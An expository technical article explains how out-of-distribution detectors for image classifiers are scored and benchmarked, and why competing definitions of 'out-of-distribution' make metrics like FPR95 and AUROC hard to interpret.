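# Why out-of-distribution inputs are hard to define, and how this weakens tests of out-of-distribution detectors

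## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is usually tested

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is software that warns when an input to a machine-learning model is unlike the data the model learned from. It runs alongside the model, gives each input a score, and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. The warning matters most where a confident wrong answer does harm, as in medical diagnosis or driving.

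Suppose a developer trains an image classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, and someone then shows it an aeroplane. The classifier outputs one probability for each animal, and the two must add up to one, so it cannot output "neither". Nothing in its training pushes it towards probabilities near 50/50 for such an image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and explains that if the aeroplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with high confidence.

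Developers fit a model to a finite collection of examples, the training data, and measure its accuracy on a test split, a part of the same collection held out of training. That accuracy carries over to real use only if later inputs come from the same source. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, meaning that each input is a separate draw from one fixed probability distribution. In machine learning, the assumption that later inputs will come from the same source is usually called the closed-world assumption. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that most existing models rely on it. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, add that developers often extend it to the data a system meets in operation, where faults, weather and changing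 surroundings can break it. An input from the same source as the training data is called in-distribution (ID), and any other input is out-of-distribution (OOD).

Designers must decide how the surrounding system responds when the detector flags an input. The system can abstain, as when a food classifier rejects a user's selfie. It can call on a person, and Yang and colleagues want a driving system to issue a warning and hand control to the driver. Or it can switch to more cautious behaviour, which for a driverless vehicle might mean coming to a safe stop. Hodge and colleagues treat planning the response as a separate design task, with a written strategy that specifies the immediate action, how to assess an alert's impact and how to carry out the later repair.

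### From input to decision

The input first passes through the classifier as usual. Near the end of the network, the classifier produces a list of numbers called features, written $h(x)$ for an input $x$, which summarise the image. The last layer turns the features into one number per class, the logit $z_k(x)$, and the class with the largest logit wins. A detector takes the logits or the features and reduces them to a single score $S(x)$. With the score oriented so that higher means more abnormal, the decision rule is the one that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark covering some 40 methods, write down:

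$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \text{OOD} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda \\ \text{ID} & \text{if } S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the threshold. Nearly all the ingenuity in the field goes into $S$. Three scores come up again and again.

*Maximum softmax probability.* The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, and the detector looks at the largest one:

$$S(x) = -\max_k p_k(x), \qquad p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

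A detector can treat a low top probability as a sign that an input may be OOD. This idea comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which found that OOD inputs tend to get lower top probabilities than inputs the model classifies correctly.

*Energy.* Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, skip the conversion to probabilities and use the overall size of the logits:

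$$S(x) = E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$$

Softmax keeps only the differences between logits. Logits of 10 and 6 give the same top probability as logits of 4 and 0, about 0.98, but the energy is about −10 for the first pair and −4 for the second.

*Mahalanobis distance.* Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, work with the features instead. They compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each training class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share, then measure how far the new input lies from the nearest class mean:

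$$S(x) = \min_c \, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales the distance so that a step in a direction where training features vary a lot counts for less than an equal step in a direction where they vary little.

Liu and colleagues give a real example of two images that the energy score separates better than the top probability does. Their classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, bird and truck. It gave a top probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, which is too close to tell the images apart. The energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

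The first two formulas measure how strongly the classifier favours the labels it knows, and the third measures distance in a space that the classifier learned for telling those labels apart. All three often track whether an input is OOD, but they can fail to, because none of them measures where the input came from. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then used dogs as the OOD inputs. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs barely better than chance.

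Liu and colleagues choose the threshold from ID data alone, so that the detector accepts a high fraction of ordinary inputs. This is convenient because held-out ID inputs are plentiful. It also means that the developer sets the false alarm rate in advance but learns the miss rate only afterwards, by testing on inputs that are supposed to be OOD.

### The standard two-dataset test

Testing a detector requires out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers often relied on low-quality or proprietary data. It credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with an easy and lasting solution, which was to reuse existing datasets. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, counted its test split as in-distribution (ID),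 and counted photographs from SUN, a collection of scenes, as OOD. They also counted typeface letters as OOD for a classifier trained on handwritten digits, and product reviews as OOD for one trained on film reviews.

In the CIFAR-10 test in OpenOOD v1.5, the tester trains a classifier on the 50,000 training images. The detector then scores 9,000 of the 10,000 held-out images, which count as ID, and images from six other datasets, which count as OOD. Two of these datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, also show distinct objects. They form the near-OOD group, meaning inputs that closely resemble the training data. The other four form the far-OOD group and contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The tester tunes the detector's settings on the remaining 1,000 held-out images and on 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 categories that don't appear in the test.

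That last provision addresses a problem in earlier work. Zhang and colleagues list several papers, including Lee and colleagues', that tuned settings on the test inputs themselves, which inflates the results. In Lee and colleagues' own test, with CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, the full Mahalanobis method caught 96% of the OOD images at a threshold where maximum softmax probability caught 32%. In OpenOOD v1.5, however, the basic Mahalanobis score performs worse than maximum softmax probability in both the near and far groups on all four of the benchmark's ID datasets. Tuning may not fully explain the reversal, since the networks and most of the OOD datasets also differ.

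### Miss rate, false alarm rate, FPR95 and AUROC

The test produces two sets of scores, and the last step is to measure how well they separate. In the cats-and-dogs example, the detector might give five held-out photographs scores of 5, 10, 15, 30 and 60, on an arbitrary scale, and five aeroplanes scores of 12, 45, 70, 80 and 90. The photograph that scores 60 might show a dog half hidden behind a sofa. The aeroplane that scores 12 is one that the classifier labels a cat with high confidence.

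The *miss rate* is the share of OOD inputs that the detector lets through. The *false alarm rate* is the share of ID inputs that it flags. Both depend on the threshold, and lowering one tends to raise the other:

| Flag scores of at least | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 40 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 65 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

To compare detectors, researchers need a common rule for setting the threshold. *FPR95* is the miss rate at the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID photographs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, which puts the threshold at 65 and FPR95 at 40%. With 9,000 ID images, the tester can reach exactly 95% by moving the threshold until the detector flags 450 of them, and then count the misses.

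*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves through every value. AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more abnormal score than a random ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 25 pairs of one aeroplane and one photograph. The aeroplane that scored 12 ranks above two photographs, the one that scored 45 ranks above four, and the other three rank above all five. That makes 21 of 25 pairs, or an AUROC of 0.84.

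AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so it can be high even when the scores themselves are unreasonable. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its top probability averaged 91%. The AUROC was still 0.90 because real digits mostly got even higher probabilities.

FPR95 and AUROC can also rank detectors differently. Liu and colleagues tested two logit-based scores, maximum softmax probability and energy, on a CIFAR-10 classifier with six OOD datasets. Switching from maximum softmax probability to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%, but raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. On the textures dataset, FPR95 improved from 59% to 53% while AUROC worsened from 0.885 to 0.852. An installed detector runs at one threshold, so the miss rate at a stated false alarm rate is closer to what an engineer needs to know. But the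 95% is a convention, and flagging one ordinary input in twenty may be far too much for a given system.

### Which class is "positive"

FPR stands for "false positive rate", but papers differ on which inputs count as positive. The definition above treats ID inputs as positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepted. Liu and colleagues use the term this way, and so does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Others call the OOD inputs positive, as one would in a medical test for a disease. For Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, FPR95 is therefore the false alarm rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the small example, catching at least 95% of the aeroplanes means catching all five, so the threshold drops to 12. The same ten scores then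 give an FPR95 of 60% under this second definition, compared with 40% under the first.

Tajwar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, report this second quantity as FNR95, a false *negative* rate, because they count ID as positive. The same name is therefore used for two quantities, one of which also has a second name. The convention can change even within a single project. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, treat ID as positive, but version 1.5 of the same benchmark treats OOD as positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) finds unacknowledged switches between the two usages in papers that cite one another. AUROC is unaffected because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, it stays the same when the classes are exchanged and the sign of the scores is reversed.

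From here on, FPR95 means only the miss rate when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, regardless of which class a paper calls positive. The other quantity is called the false alarm rate at 95% detection.

### What the second dataset stands for

Each of these numbers describes a detector's performance on a particular pair of datasets. With its threshold fixed on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues' energy detector missed 8% of one set of cropped scene pictures and 53% of the textures. The miss rate depends on the dataset, so an average over six datasets describes only those six. Researchers also haven't settled on which datasets to average over. Zhang and colleagues charted the test settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pattern.

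The tester also has to decide which images in the second dataset count as out-of-distribution (OOD). Before using Tiny ImageNet against CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 of its images because they overlapped with CIFAR. On a literal reading, those images were OOD because they came from a different collection, but this benchmark judged images by whether they showed one of the ten known classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes make similarity hard to judge by content, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD datasets into near and far by how well existing detectors did on them. The test's categories therefore depend partly on the detectors being tested.

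The calculations of miss rates and AUROC are sound if the in-distribution and OOD labels are correct, but they can't determine what the labels should be. A tester therefore needs a separate justification for calling the second dataset OOD.

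## Competing definitions of out-of-distribution

Researchers define OOD in several ways. Zhang and colleagues looked for a formal definition when they built OpenOOD v1.5 and found none, even in the field's founding papers. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that this ambiguity may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on models that can estimate their own uncertainty, describes a common split between researchers who count only new classes as OOD and those who also count changes of style, context or domain.

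At least seven definitions of "out-of-distribution" are in use. They differ in whether they can classify a single input, what threshold someone has to choose, and whether the classification changes when the model changes. The first difference matters most for testing, because a detector classifies each input separately. The tester therefore needs a label for each input, which a definition that applies only to whole collections can't provide.

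### A different source

The commonest definition is the literal one already given, in which an OOD input comes from a different source than the training data. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, still uses it. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write this as a statistical test on one input $x$. Let $P$ be the training distribution and $\mathcal{Q}$ a collection of other distributions. The detector has to choose between two hypotheses:

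$$H_0: x \sim P \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_A: x \sim Q \ \text{ for some } Q \in \mathcal{Q}$$

Both hypotheses concern where $x$ came from, and the same $x$ can often come from either source. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) gives a simple example. The training data are numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the second source is a Gaussian with the same mean but a much smaller standard deviation. Any number the second source produces could also have come from the first.

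Suppose the smaller standard deviation is 0.1 and the detector receives the number 0.05. At 0.05, the second source's density is about nine times the first's. If both sources send equally many inputs, there is a 90% chance that this one came from the second source. If the second source sends one input in a hundred, the chance is 8%. The number's value alone therefore can't determine whether it is OOD.

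When the tester knows both distributions, the best possible test compares this ratio of densities with a threshold (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). But testers rarely know the second distribution, and if they leave it unspecified, some differences are undetectable. Jaziri and colleagues extend an earlier proof that for almost any single score, there are distributions that differ from the training distribution but produce exactly the same distribution of scores. For example, suppose the training photographs are half cats and half dogs, and a detector's scores are distributed identically for both animals. A source that sends nine cats for every dog has a different distribution of photographs but the same distribution of scores, so no threshold on that score can separate the two sources. No individual cat photograph would be unusual in the training set either.

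Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, apply the definition to collections instead, calling test data OOD when the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from the training distribution. The cat-heavy source is OOD under this definition, whichever model receives its photographs. But this gives the tester an OOD label only for the collection as a whole, not for each photograph.

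### Low density, or outside the support

An input might also count as OOD if it falls where the training distribution has little or no probability density, which is probability per unit of length, area or volume. The region where the density is above zero is roughly the distribution's support.

The formal definition that Zhang and colleagues wrote for OpenOOD v1.5 is of this kind. A distribution is OOD if, for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a region $D$ such that

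$$P_{\text{OOD}}(D) > \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{ID}}(D) < \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } \varepsilon > 0$$

Under this definition, nearly all of the OOD probability lies where the ID probability is arbitrarily small. Read strictly, this means the two distributions cannot overlap, because only a probability of zero is smaller than every positive number. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car and a dataset of animals. They calculate probabilities over pairs of an input and its label, and a car photograph labeled "car" never occurs in the animal data. The definition therefore depends heavily on the labels, because new classes give new pairs however similar the images are. The definition also compares two distributions, so classifying a single input requires a further rule.

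The usual rule flags an input $x$ as OOD if its density $p(x)$ is at or below a threshold $\lambda$, which is set so that, say, 95% of ID inputs have densities above it. The other 5% then count as OOD even though they came from the training source. Li and colleagues likewise note that a point in a low-density region may be an outlier but does not necessarily indicate a shift in distribution.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) also points out that infinitely many regions contain 95% of the probability. For a standard Gaussian, such a region could leave out both tails beyond ±1.96, the upper tail above 1.64, or a narrow strip within 0.063 of the mean. A density threshold leaves out the two tails because the density is lowest there. But the density at a point depends on the scale used to record the measurement.

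**Changing the coordinates.** If a function $f$ re-expresses each measurement $x$ on a new scale, the density at the corresponding point becomes

$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Stretching a region lowers its probability density, and squeezing it raises the density. If $f$ is the cumulative distribution function, it replaces each measurement with the share of the distribution that lies below it. Its slope at $x$ is $p(x)$, so the new density is $p(x)/p(x) = 1$ at every point between 0 and 1.

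On the original scale of a standard Gaussian, the density at 0 is 90 times the density at 3. On the new scale, those measurements become 0.5 and 0.9987, and both have a density of 1. The change is reversible, so it loses no information. But a density threshold now flags nothing if it is below 1 and everything otherwise.

The same change of coordinates works for any continuous one-dimensional density that is positive throughout its range. Le Lan and Dinh extend it to many dimensions. They also show that other changes of coordinates can give each point almost any density, including densities that reverse the original ranking of points.

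Le Lan and Dinh accept that coordinates designed to defeat a detector are rare in practice, but ordinary pixel values also result from choices about sensors, processing and image size. In their example with plain colour values, a mostly black image contains a few white pixels. A viewer would see the white pixels as the anomalies, but their values fall in such a narrow range that their density matches that of the black ones. A density threshold picks out a shade of dark grey instead, even when the distribution is known perfectly.

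**The empty centre of a large Gaussian.** The second problem appears without any change of coordinates. Draw 1,000 independent numbers from a standard Gaussian and treat them as one point in 1,000 dimensions. The logarithm of the density at a point $x$ is

$$\log p(x) = -500 \log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2$$

where $\lVert x \rVert$ is the point's distance from the origin, also called its length. The density is highest at the origin. The squared length, however, is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so a typical sample has a length of about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$. Nearly all samples have lengths between 29 and 34. The log density at the origin is about 500 higher than at a typical sample, but in practice nobody will ever draw a point near it. Density is probability per unit of volume, and the volume near the origin is tiny compared with the volume of the shell where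 the samples lie. A density threshold would accept the origin as the most normal input possible.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with real images. Glow, a model that learns a density for images, gives photographs of house numbers a higher density than the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on. Yet none of the images that researchers generate from this model look like house numbers. Zhang and Wischik don't find such a result paradoxical, because data with the same mean as the training data but less variation will tend to fall where the density is high.

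Nalisnick and colleagues propose accepting inputs whose log density is close to the average for training data, a region called the typical set. In the Gaussian example, this method accepts points with lengths near 31.6 and correctly rejects the origin. But it also accepts a list of 1,000 ones, which has a length of 31.6 although it looks nothing like a random sample. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that the typical set is hard to define for anything beyond simple distributions. The change of coordinates also defeats this method, because it gives every point the same density and so makes them all typical.

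Le Lan and Dinh favour the ratio of two densities, one for the training data and one for a specified alternative, as do Zhang and Wischik. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same amount, so the ratio stays the same. However, someone has to guess how OOD inputs are distributed, which brings back the problem of naming a second source. A density threshold alone can classify a single input, but only after someone has chosen the coordinates and the cut-off. The definition does not depend on the classifier, although in practice the answer depends on the model that estimates the density.

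### A new class

When Zhang and colleagues removed overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet, they used a simpler rule, under which an image is OOD if its correct label is not among the classifier's classes. Researchers call such a change in classes semantic shift. The rule can be applied to a single image and needs no numerical threshold. Nothing about the classifier matters except its list of classes, so two networks with the same list get the same OOD labels.

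In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) consider novelty better defined than other kinds of OOD. They note that a dinosaur is clearly OOD for CIFAR-10, but give a heavily brightened photograph of a dog as a difficult case, because it may have lost so much detail that it no longer deserves the label "dog".

Whether a damaged picture of a dog is still ID depends on what its label describes. If the label describes the object in front of the camera, "dog" remains correct however bad the damage, and even a completely white image could be ID. If the label describes what a viewer can see in the image, "dog" stops being correct at some point, but the list of classes doesn't define that point. Le Lan and Dinh take the first view in their analysis, treating the image as one way of recording an underlying object. Testers who keep the original labels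 for damaged images usually take the same view without having to decide.

Even an undamaged image can be hard to classify as in-distribution or out-of-distribution if the class has unclear boundaries. Yang and colleagues discuss a detector for things that are not hot dogs, whose designer has to treat French and American hot dogs as one class. Designers of such detectors also often assume that every input will be a realistic image, which leaves it unclear how to classify a sketch of a hot dog. Zhang and Wischik find "semantics" so hard to define rigorously that definitions of out-of-distribution based on it can seem ad hoc, though they accept that labels capture some semantic information.

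One could ask people to decide which inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD). Guérin and colleagues describe an OOD dataset for ImageNet that includes only images two independent annotators both labelled OOD. This helps with the clear cases but leaves out the less clear ones. Guérin and colleagues also object that the images people find difficult may not be the ones a network struggles with.

### A changed appearance

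Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on pictures of dogs on grass that is then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog", whereas a fox would belong to a new class.

Researchers disagree about whether the dog in the raincoat is OOD. Jaziri and colleagues count corrupted images as OOD. So do researchers in what Yang and colleagues call sensory anomaly detection, which includes industrial inspection and forgery recognition. An inspector looking for a scratch wants to know about any change on the surface. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry image of a dog as ID because a good classifier should still recognise the dog. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the systems are for, although some test sets mix the two conventions.

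If changes of appearance do count, someone has to decide how large a change is enough. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images by increasing factors and measured the accuracy of one network, a ResNet-34:

| Brightness factor | Accuracy | Change from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.937 | |
| 2 | 0.804 | −0.133 |
| 3 | 0.552 | −0.252 |
| 4 | 0.379 | −0.173 |

The series has no natural cut-off. At factor 2, the network still classifies four in five images correctly, and at factor 4 it still does far better than the one in ten expected from guessing among ten equally common classes. Accuracy drops most between factors 2 and 3, but the largest drop might fall elsewhere with another network or smaller steps. Guérin and colleagues used factor 3 to make OOD images for their main experiments, and the ResNet-34 classifies more than half of such images correctly.

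Testers can label each altered image because they chose its brightness factor. A photograph from real use comes with no original. It may be very bright because the camera failed, or because it shows a white cat in snow. To classify it, someone has to define normal brightness and how far from normal counts as out-of-distribution. The label does not depend on the model unless the tester uses the model's accuracy to choose the cut-off.

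### Outside the convex hull of the training data

OOD could be defined geometrically, as lying outside the convex hull of the training data. This definition needs no cut-off, because every input is either in the hull or outside it. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between any two points in the region. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the hull to separate interpolation, which happens inside it, from extrapolation, which happens outside.

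The trouble is that almost every new image would be OOD. Each added dimension gives a point another direction in which it can stick out beyond the data. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem on how many training points $N$ are needed before a new point is likely to fall inside. As $d$ grows, the requirement approaches

$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

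At 100 dimensions, the formula gives about 11 trillion points. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, for which the formula gives a 459-digit number, while the training set contains 50,000 images. Real images don't fill a ball evenly, so these figures are only a guide. But Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern with real data. They took the features that a pretrained network computes for CIFAR images and checked how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 10 randomly chosen features, 92% did. The share fell to 21% with 20 features and to 0% with 30.

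Balestriero and colleagues concluded that an input's being outside the convex hull of the training data is a poor guide to whether a model will perform well on it, since successful models routinely handle such inputs. Guérin and colleagues infer that, for detection, only the training data themselves are unambiguously in-distribution. The hull also includes some strange inputs. For example, an equal blend of two training photographs, one of a dog and one of a truck, lies inside it by definition.

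The convex hull definition can be modified in two ways, but both require choices, and its appeal was that it required none. The first is to use distance from the hull, which requires a threshold. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) considers CIFAR-10 images before and after shuffling all their pixel values. Test images fall outside the hull in both cases, but the unshuffled ones are much closer to it. The second is to compute the hull in a different space, which makes the answer depend on the model. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer into a few dimensions and found that most test samples then lay inside the hull. Even so, Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that hull membership does not seem to be the relevant criterion.

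### Outside the operational design domain

Safety engineers usually start from the operational design domain (ODD), a written description of the conditions under which a system is meant to work. It might state the countries where a vehicle may drive and the heaviest rain and strongest wind it may drive in. Hodge and colleagues base the distinction between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs on these limits. An image recorded in heavier rain than the limit is then OOD, whatever it looks like and whichever model receives it.

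This differs from a definition based on the training distribution. An ODD says which conditions are allowed, but it need not say how often each one occurs. A training distribution also has frequencies, and these come from whatever data the developers managed to collect. Hodge and colleagues draw the relationship as a set of nested regions and use a traffic-sign detector for European roads as their example:

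- *W* is everything that the system could possibly meet in the world.
- *C* is the ODD, a part of *W*. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside it.
- *M* is the part of the ODD that the model covers. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images may lie inside *C* but outside *M*.
- *B* marks gaps within *M*. If the developers tune training for the best overall score, the model may fail to learn a particular sign.

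The rare sign and the unlearned sign are both inside the ODD, but Hodge and colleagues count them as OOD for the model. A system may therefore be unable to handle an input that its specification allows. Conversely, a model trained partly on pictures taken in heavier rain than the ODD permits may handle a downpour well, even though the downpour is outside the ODD.

The ODD can classify a single input using the limits that the engineers wrote down, provided that the conditions in which the system recorded it are known. An image alone may not reveal the wind speed or the country, so the system may need other sensors or a map. At the highest level of vehicle automation, the ODD covers the whole world. *C* then equals *W*, so nothing lies outside the ODD, and every remaining OOD input is due to a gap in the model or its data.

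### A set on which accuracy is too low

Guérin and colleagues offer another definition, which they consider less ambiguous than the usual ones. They call a set of images OOD for a model if the model's accuracy on that set falls below a level the user has chosen.

Once the user picks a minimum accuracy, it is clear which images in their brightness series are OOD. If the minimum is 80%, the images at factor 2 just meet it, at 80.4%, and those at factors 3 and 4 are OOD. If it is 90%, the images at factor 2 are OOD as well. If it is 50%, only those at factor 4 are. New classes also fit the definition, since a model that has no label for dinosaurs gets every dinosaur wrong.

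But the definition depends on the model, and a better network could make the same images ID. It also can't be applied to individual images, because accuracy on one image is always 0% or 100%. The classification also depends on how images are grouped. Suppose the requirement is 80% and the tester mixes original images with images at factor 3. If half of the set is original, the expected accuracy is about 74% and the whole set is OOD, including the undamaged photographs. Raising the share of originals to three quarters increases the expected accuracy to about 84%, which makes the whole set ID, including the damaged images.

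Guérin and colleagues suggest that the definition could help detect a drop in performance over time. For the separate problem of deciding whether to trust the next input, they prefer to label each input the model gets wrong as out-of-model-scope (OMS), whatever its source.

### Choosing a definition for an application

The seven definitions place different demands on a tester:

| An input is OOD if it... | Can it classify a single input? | What someone has to choose | Does it depend on the model? |
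|---|---|---|---|
| comes from a different distribution | No, if both sources can produce it | The second source; a test also needs a cut-off | No |
| has low density or lies outside the support | Yes, given a density threshold | The coordinates and the threshold | Not on the classifier, but the density usually comes from another model |
| belongs to a new class | Yes, if the image still shows what it is | The list of classes and their edges | Only on its list of classes |
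| has a changed appearance | Yes, given a reference for normal appearance | How much change is enough | No, unless accuracy sets the cut-off |
| lies outside the convex hull of the training data | Yes, but almost every new image is OOD | Nothing for pixels; a distance or a feature space in revised versions | Only when the hull uses the model's features |
| falls outside the ODD | Yes, if the conditions are known | The limits of each condition | No |
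| belongs to a set with low accuracy | No | The accuracy level and the grouping | Yes |

One reply to these difficulties is that nobody needs a universal definition. Yang and colleagues say that the concept of "normal" should be clear and reflect the real task, and Hodge and colleagues want engineers to set the limits before development begins. The developers of the European sign detector could count an input as OOD if it comes from outside Europe, shows heavier rain than the stated limit, or shows a sign missing from their list. They could then label most test inputs consistently, and their miss rate would have a clear meaning.

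This is a good answer to the charge that OOD has no usable meaning, but it leaves several decisions to judgement. Someone has to pick the exact limit on rain, even if the detector's task is the same just above it. The written conditions may omit something that matters, such as stickers that cover half of a sign. And the ODD doesn't specify how many training examples of a rare sign are enough for the model to cover it. A warning about that sign counts as a false alarm if the developers call the sign ID because the specification allows it, but as a success if they call it OOD because the model has hardly seen it.

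Another team may have good reasons to define out-of-distribution differently, and its miss rate will then apply to a different task. Farquhar and Gal give researchers a template for stating which kinds of shift they considered, so that readers can tell whether two results concern the same kinds.

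## Why success on one kind of outlier does not carry over to another

The developers of the European sign detector might count both heavy rain and unlisted signs as OOD. Suppose their detector misses 10% of the rainy images and 60% of the unlisted signs. With the same detector, threshold and definition of OOD, the miss rate is 15% if nine in ten OOD test images show rain and the rest show unlisted signs, but 55% if those proportions are reversed.

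Let $Q$ be the distribution of the OOD inputs, or outliers, that the detector receives. The false alarm rate does not depend on $Q$, but the miss rate is undefined until we specify $Q$, including how often each kind of outlier occurs.

### The best detector depends on the outliers

The choice of $Q$ also determines which detector is best. Think of the false alarm rate as a budget. Flagging a small region around $x$ costs an amount proportional to the ID density $p(x)$ and catches outliers in proportion to their density $q(x)$. To catch as many as possible, the detector should flag the regions where outliers are densest relative to ID inputs, and stop when the budget runs out. The best score is therefore

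$$S^*(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ratio catches the most outliers at every false alarm rate. Zhang and Wischik point out that it therefore also has the highest possible AUROC. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the ratio depends only on where the inputs fall, not on the classifier's task or errors.

Suppose the ID inputs are numbers from $N(0,1)$, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outliers come from $N(2,1)$. The ratio is

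$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{e^{-(x-2)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{2x-2}$$

It rises with $x$, so the best detector treats the largest numbers as the most abnormal. A developer who has seen only ID data has no reason to suspect large positive numbers more than large negative ones, and might score each number by its distance from 0 instead.

To compare the two detectors, let $X$ be a random ID number and $Y$ a random outlier. The difference $Y-X$ has mean 2 and variance 2. Scoring by $x$ ranks the pair correctly when $Y > X$, so

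$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(Y - X > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2}{\sqrt 2}\right) \approx 0.921$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Scoring by distance ranks the pair correctly when $|Y| > |X|$, which is the same as $(Y-X)(Y+X) > 0$. The sum $Y+X$ also has mean 2 and variance 2. Its covariance with the difference is $\text{Var}(Y) - \text{Var}(X) = 0$, and for Gaussian variables like these, zero covariance means independence. The product is positive when both factors are positive or both are negative, so

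$$\text{AUROC} = 0.9214^2 + 0.0786^2 \approx 0.855$$

Now move the outliers to $N(-2,1)$. Distance from 0 still gives 0.855, by symmetry. Scoring by $x$ gives $\Phi(-2/\sqrt2) \approx 0.079$, far worse than chance. The table adds two more sources of outliers, and the miss rate when each detector flags 5% of ID numbers:

| Outliers | Distance from 0: AUROC | Distance from 0: miss rate | Size of $x$: AUROC | Size of $x$: miss rate |
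|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N(2,1)$ | 0.855 | 48% | 0.921 | 36% |
| $N(-2,1)$ | 0.855 | 48% | 0.079 | over 99.9% |
| equal mix of the two | 0.855 | 48% | 0.500 | 68% |
| mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.063 | 100% | 0.500 | 100% |

For the equal mix, distance from 0 is the best possible score, because the density ratio rises with distance in both directions. But it is not a safe default, because in the last row the outliers sit closer to 0 than most ID numbers do, and the best detector would flag the numbers nearest 0. *FLatS* (2023) gives figures for such a case, where the ID density is higher at 0 than at 1, but the density ratio is 10 at 0 and practically zero at 1.

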